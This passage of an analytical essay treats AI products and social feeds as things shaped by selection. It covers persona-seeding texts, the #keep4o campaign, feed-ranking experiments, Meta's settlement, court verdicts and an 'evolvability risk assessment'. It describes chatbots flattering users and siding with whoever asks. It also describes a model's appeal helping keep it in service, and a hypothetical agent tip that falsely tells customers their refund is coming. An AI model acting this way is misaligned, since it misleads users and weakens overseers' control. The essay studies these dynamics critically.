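A later essay on the same forum, *Persona Parasitology*, argued that the replicator is the text, not the persona. People copy the text, and a persona appears when a model reads it. The persona is like a sneeze, which spreads a cold virus but does not itself reproduce. The persona's manner is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the text is. A persona could be gentle with its user even if the text behind it spread by taking over people's lives.

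The essay used the biology of parasites to make predictions for late 2026, which is a better use of the comparison than finding a parasite to match every past event. If the texts are evolving as parasites do, they should split into distinct types suited to different routes, such as online forums and training data. They should also change as companies learn to block them. The harm they do should depend on how they spread. A text that needs one user to keep posting for months spreads more if that user stays well enough to post, while a text that reaches new readers quickly can do more damage and still spread.

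To test this, someone would need dated copies of many texts. They could give early and late versions to the same chatbot, count how often each brings out a persona, and compare the results with those for mystical writing that nobody passed on. They would also have to find out whether readers pass on the later versions more often. A growing number of posts would not be enough evidence, because people may have become more interested in the subject.

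The retirement of GPT-4o offers another test. If the personas came from that model's own tendencies, they should have become rarer when people moved to models without those tendencies. If the personas came mainly from the texts, the same texts should still produce similar personas in other models.

Users' own reasons are a serious rival explanation for the spread of seeds, and may be enough to explain it, as with the breeder's taste for floppy ears. Many people who post seeds know what they are doing, and may want to preserve a companion or campaign for AI rights. Chatbots also complicate the comparison with a virus, which mutates blindly, because a chatbot that writes a seed can draw on what it has read about persuading people.

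Calling something a parasite also requires evidence of harm, and some users say that their persona helped them. If harmful texts count as parasites and helpful ones as partners, the theory will fit every outcome unless its supporters say beforehand which texts should be harmful and which helpful.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Other users campaigned to keep an entire model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many people protested, some under the slogan #keep4o. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

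GPT-4o is at least a partial exception to Boudry's view that a deployed chatbot has no interests. People grew attached to it, perhaps partly because it flattered them, and their attachment helped keep it in service for about six more months. An equally capable but colder model would probably have had fewer defenders.

The campaign mainly prolonged the model's use, which isn't reproduction. OpenAI had made GPT-5 less validating, so it inherited less of what the protesters loved. But the company promised to make GPT-5 warmer after users complained, and a trait that returns in this way has something like descendants.

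The protesters had their own motives. Some missed the model's company, and others preferred it for writing. To show that GPT-4o had recruited them, researchers would have to find that its replies urged users to defend it, and that users who received such replies were more likely to protest than similar users who did not.

OpenAI decided to bring GPT-4o back and later decided to retire it, so this was a breeder scenario, although the customers were unusually vocal. The company could withdraw the model because it had not published the weights. If it had, people who loved GPT-4o could have kept running copies, altering them and passing on the versions they liked best.

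## Changing what is selected, and who answers for it

Retiring GPT-4o removed one model from use, but it did not by itself change how OpenAI would choose the next one. A company that keeps selecting for the same thing will probably get it again. Someone who finds a harmful pressure can change the selection criterion, add a second measure, slow or stop the selection cycle, or control the copying.

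### Changing the criterion

The most direct remedy is to stop favouring whatever does the harm. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). They ran the study on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 American election campaign, without the platform's help. The 1,256 people who completed it had installed a browser extension that re-ranked their feeds as they opened them. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts expressing at least four counted as polarising.

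After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, it pushed polarising posts far down the feed, so the treated group saw 91 per cent fewer of them than a control group. In a separate experiment with 529 people, it added polarising posts, and the treated group saw 23 per cent more.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The effects are small and uncertain, but a week is a short time. The last survey came the day after the experiment,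 so it can't show whether the feelings lasted.

A company would also want to know whether the change makes people use the product less. The researchers found no significant difference in time spent on X, visits, reposts or likes. But they had told participants to use X every day, so it is hard to tell whether people would otherwise have gradually stopped using it. A study of this size could also miss a drop of 1 or 2 per cent, which would matter to a large company.

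Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts drew no more than moderate ones. In Sober's terms, a feed that ranks by engagement may select *for* politics, with selection *of* hostility as a side effect. If so, a platform could demote hostile posts and keep most of what draws people in.

### Adding a measure that the first cannot buy

A second measure adds little protection if whatever inflates the first inflates it too. Flattery can raise both ratings and return visits, so a company that tracks both is hardly better protected against selecting for flattery than one that tracks only ratings.

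Even a good second measure can fail if the company adds the scores together. Suppose version A of a chatbot scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for approval, while version B scores 70 and 85. B wins by 155 to 150 because its higher approval outweighs its lower accuracy. If the company instead rejects any version that scores below 80 for accuracy, B loses regardless of its approval score.

OpenAI's main reward signal had been a second measure of this kind, limiting flattery until other signals outweighed that signal. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of laboratories is less hopeful. Even a heavy penalty for failed replications did little when the most successful laboratories were careless ones that had escaped the penalty.

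### Slowing or cutting the cycle

Testing less often doesn't reduce the pressure if each test becomes more selective to match. Measuring the results later can help when the harm takes time to show, as when users quit an app that has annoyed them.

Cutting the cycle means stopping a product's effects on people from feeding back into what the company keeps. In a toy world, Krueger and colleagues' mitigation did this for artificial learners, which then passed the tests they had previously failed. A much larger trial on real people is about to begin.

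In August 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agreed to settle claims by most American states that it had designed features that drive compulsive use by children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which need a court's approval. Users under 18 would get two hours a day by default, no access between midnight and 6 am unless a parent allowed it, and no notifications at night or during school. Meta would also stop showing them like counts. Hiding the counts would interfere with the process Brady and colleagues studied, in which approval taught people to express more outrage, although friends could still show approval in comments.

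Teenagers could also choose a feed that their own behaviour doesn't shape. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects that this feed isn't the default, so the cycle continues for everyone who leaves the setting alone. The earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram suggest that such a feed would do little to reduce political hostility.

### Controlling what gets copied

OpenAI could roll back its flattering update because it held every copy of the model. But a company that controls its model files may still let other things spread.

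Suppose a firm runs 100 customer-service agents on one unchanging model. After each call, an agent can save a tip to a shared file, and the agents reuse and reword tips from calls that ended quickly. The tip "Say that the refund is on its way" ends calls quickly whether or not the refund is on its way. It could spread through the whole service without anyone retraining the model, and a safety test of the model alone would not find it.

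Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for systems like this. Assessors would examine the whole system around a model and check whether it contains a working evolutionary loop. The assessment would cover at least five properties.

| Property | What assessors would look for | In the customer-service example |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Copies or new instances that the system starts by itself | Software that starts more agents when calls pile up |
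| Heredity | Prompts, memories, tools or code that persist | The shared file of tips |
| Variation | Rewriting, further training, merging or self-modification | Agents rewording the tips |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, engagement, sales or success at evasion | Preference for tips from short calls |
| Access | Browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures | The refund system |

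Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories and modifications each version inherited. With these records, the firm could trace the refund tip to the call where it began and find every agent that used it. Rana and Singh would also allow release only if agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, developers could revoke any variant, and tests had confirmed that shutdown works in unfamiliar conditions.

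The proposal includes no data and doesn't say how much of each property is too much. The firm could find out by running the agents twice, once normally and once with tips copied at random. If the false refund tip spread only in the normal run, the firm would have measured selection instead of just listing the properties it requires. An assessment confined to the firm's own systems could still miss texts that people copy by hand, such as the seeds that bring out spiral personas.

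### What else moves, and what gets through

A remedy can succeed by its own measure while a correlated trait changes unnoticed. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, politics made up 32 per cent of the posts people saw before the intervention, and polarising posts made up 10.6 per cent. Removing every polarising post would cut politics to about 24 per cent of what remained, so some participants may have felt warmer towards their opponents because they saw less politics. An exploratory analysis does point to hostility as the cause, since people whose feeds contained more partisan animosity ended up colder. But a platform that adopted the method should also check whether its users had become less informed, which a feeling thermometer doesn't measure.

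A barrier that stops most of something also favours whatever can get past it. Suppose an infection contains 100 million bacteria, of which 100 resist a drug. The drug kills all but one in 10,000 of the ordinary bacteria and none of the resistant ones. About 10,000 ordinary bacteria survive, so the patient feels much better, but the resistant share has risen from one in a million to about one in a hundred. If the infection grows back and the patient takes the same drug again, the surviving resistant bacteria will outnumber the surviving ordinary ones by about a hundred to one.

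The rule for demoting posts could work in the same way. It moves a post down the feed if the post expresses four of the eight attitudes, but not if it expresses only three. If all of X used this rule, hostile posts with three would reach more readers than those with four, and people would copy what seemed to work without needing to know the rule. The experiment could not show this, because only its participants saw the altered feeds and everyone else on X kept writing for the old ranking.

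Meta's settlement has gaps too. According to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?*, direct messages don't count towards the two-hour limit, which gives the company a reason to move activity into messages. The limits also apply only to users Meta identifies as under 18. Teenagers who pass as adults would keep the unrestricted product and so make up a growing share of the heaviest young users.

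Teenagers restricted on one app can also move to another. In announcing the agreement, Meta (2026) wrote that it "cannot do it alone" and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. This is a convenient argument for a company to make about its competitors, but limits on one app do favour the apps without them. To address this, the states wrote into the settlement that if other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night-time block grows from six hours to nine.

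Doctors treating tuberculosis prescribe several drugs at once, because bacteria that resist one will probably die from another. A company can similarly combine checks with different blind spots. It can also hold back one test and never use it to decide which version to train or release. If scores on the other tests keep improving but scores on this one don't, the company may be selecting for passing those tests.

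### Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm

A breeder who selects puppies for flat faces can end up with dogs that struggle to breathe. With the first litters, she may not have known this would happen. But if she keeps choosing the flattest faces after a vet explains the connection, she is responsible for the result, even though she doesn't want the dogs to suffer and their genes have no intentions.

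People who run AI products can be responsible in the same way for choosing a measure carelessly, or for keeping it after they have seen what it does. How much they are to blame depends on what they knew or could easily have found out, and on whether they had the power to change the measure. An executive who set the target usually had more of that power than an engineer who carried out the decision, who may have had little.

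Talk of incentives can obscure who is responsible. The engineer can point to the target, the executive to the investors and the investors to the competition, until nobody seems responsible for the harm. All of them may be describing a real pressure. But a manager can choose a different metric or delay a release, whereas Alchian's stranded travellers could not change where the petrol was. OpenAI withdrew a version that had won its live test, so the pressure to keep it could be resisted.

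Those who prefer to talk about incentives rightly reply that blaming individuals can leave the criterion in place. If a company dismisses a manager for a harmful product and gives his successor the same growth target, it should expect a similar product. The Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group, makes this complaint about the settlement in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026). Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so on this view it can remove the like counts and still have the reason it built them. The group calculates that the payments of about $1.7 billion a year equal roughly ten days of Meta's profit.

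This argument is a strong reason not to blame whoever was closest to the harm, but a weak reason to blame nobody, because people choose the criterion. If they expect to answer for a measure they know is hurting people, they have a reason to change it, and changing it gives the next manager a different target.

### What courts have asked

American courts have recently heard cases about harmful design in social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a young woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She sued for negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be negligent without wanting to hurt anyone.

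The jurors' findings against YouTube depended little on intent. Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked whether the company was negligent in its design or operation, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming KGM. It also asked whether YouTube knew, or should reasonably have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors, and whether it had failed to warn them. The jurors answered yes to all of these questions.

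The jury's finding about Meta and YouTube's state of mind doubled the damages. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, having decided that the companies acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Compensation required only negligence, so the verdict is only partly an example of liability without bad intent.

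The companies relied mainly on Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Meta argued that infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as the user moves down the page, had merely led KGM to content that others had made. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument before the trial. *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025) holds that a company can be liable for harm from the feature itself, even if the feature also kept a user watching harmful content, and that a jury had to decide whether the feature or the content had caused KGM's injuries.

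That is hard to decide, because users always encounter infinite scroll and content together. An experiment that showed similar users the same posts with and without infinite scroll could help, but it could not settle what happened to one child years ago. Kuhl upheld the verdict in June 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding substantial evidence that YouTube used features that "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", regardless of the content.

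Both companies have appealed, so higher courts may still disagree. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the next Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in November, when Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled with the two plaintiffs. Meta's settlement with the states also ended a trial without a verdict, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. However, Meta lost a case in New Mexico over harm to children, and The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) puts the total penalties at $942 million.

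A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker will find it harder to argue that somebody else produced the content. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. These duties apply whatever the operator intended, but operators can still choose between versions of a chatbot by how long people keep using them. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating that choice, because it bans certain manipulative techniques that have the objective "or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour and causing significant harm.

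### Two mistakes about AI products

A student notices that her chatbot ends almost every answer by offering to do more, such as turning the answer into a quiz, and concludes that the company designed the offers to keep her hooked. She could be right, and a record of tests comparing how long people stayed with and without the offers would be good evidence. But the offers may have spread without anyone planning longer conversations, because people who rated answers during training liked the ones that suggested a next step. Blaming the company's motives could also lead her to switch to a company she likes better, whose chatbot has learned the same habit from the same kind of ratings.

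The opposite mistake is to trust a product because it has no motives. Suppose a man quarrels with his brother over who should look after their mother, and asks a chatbot which of them is right. He trusts its answer more than his wife's because it has no stake in the family. But the chatbot can be biased without having a stake. If its makers kept the versions that people rated highly, they may have selected for taking the side of whoever is asking. Bathroom scales have no motives either, and people can rely on them because the manufacturer checked them against known weights. The man can roughly check the chatbot's answer by switching off its memory and describing the quarrel in a new conversation as though he were his brother. If the chatbot now takes his brother's side, its first answer mainly reflected who was asking.
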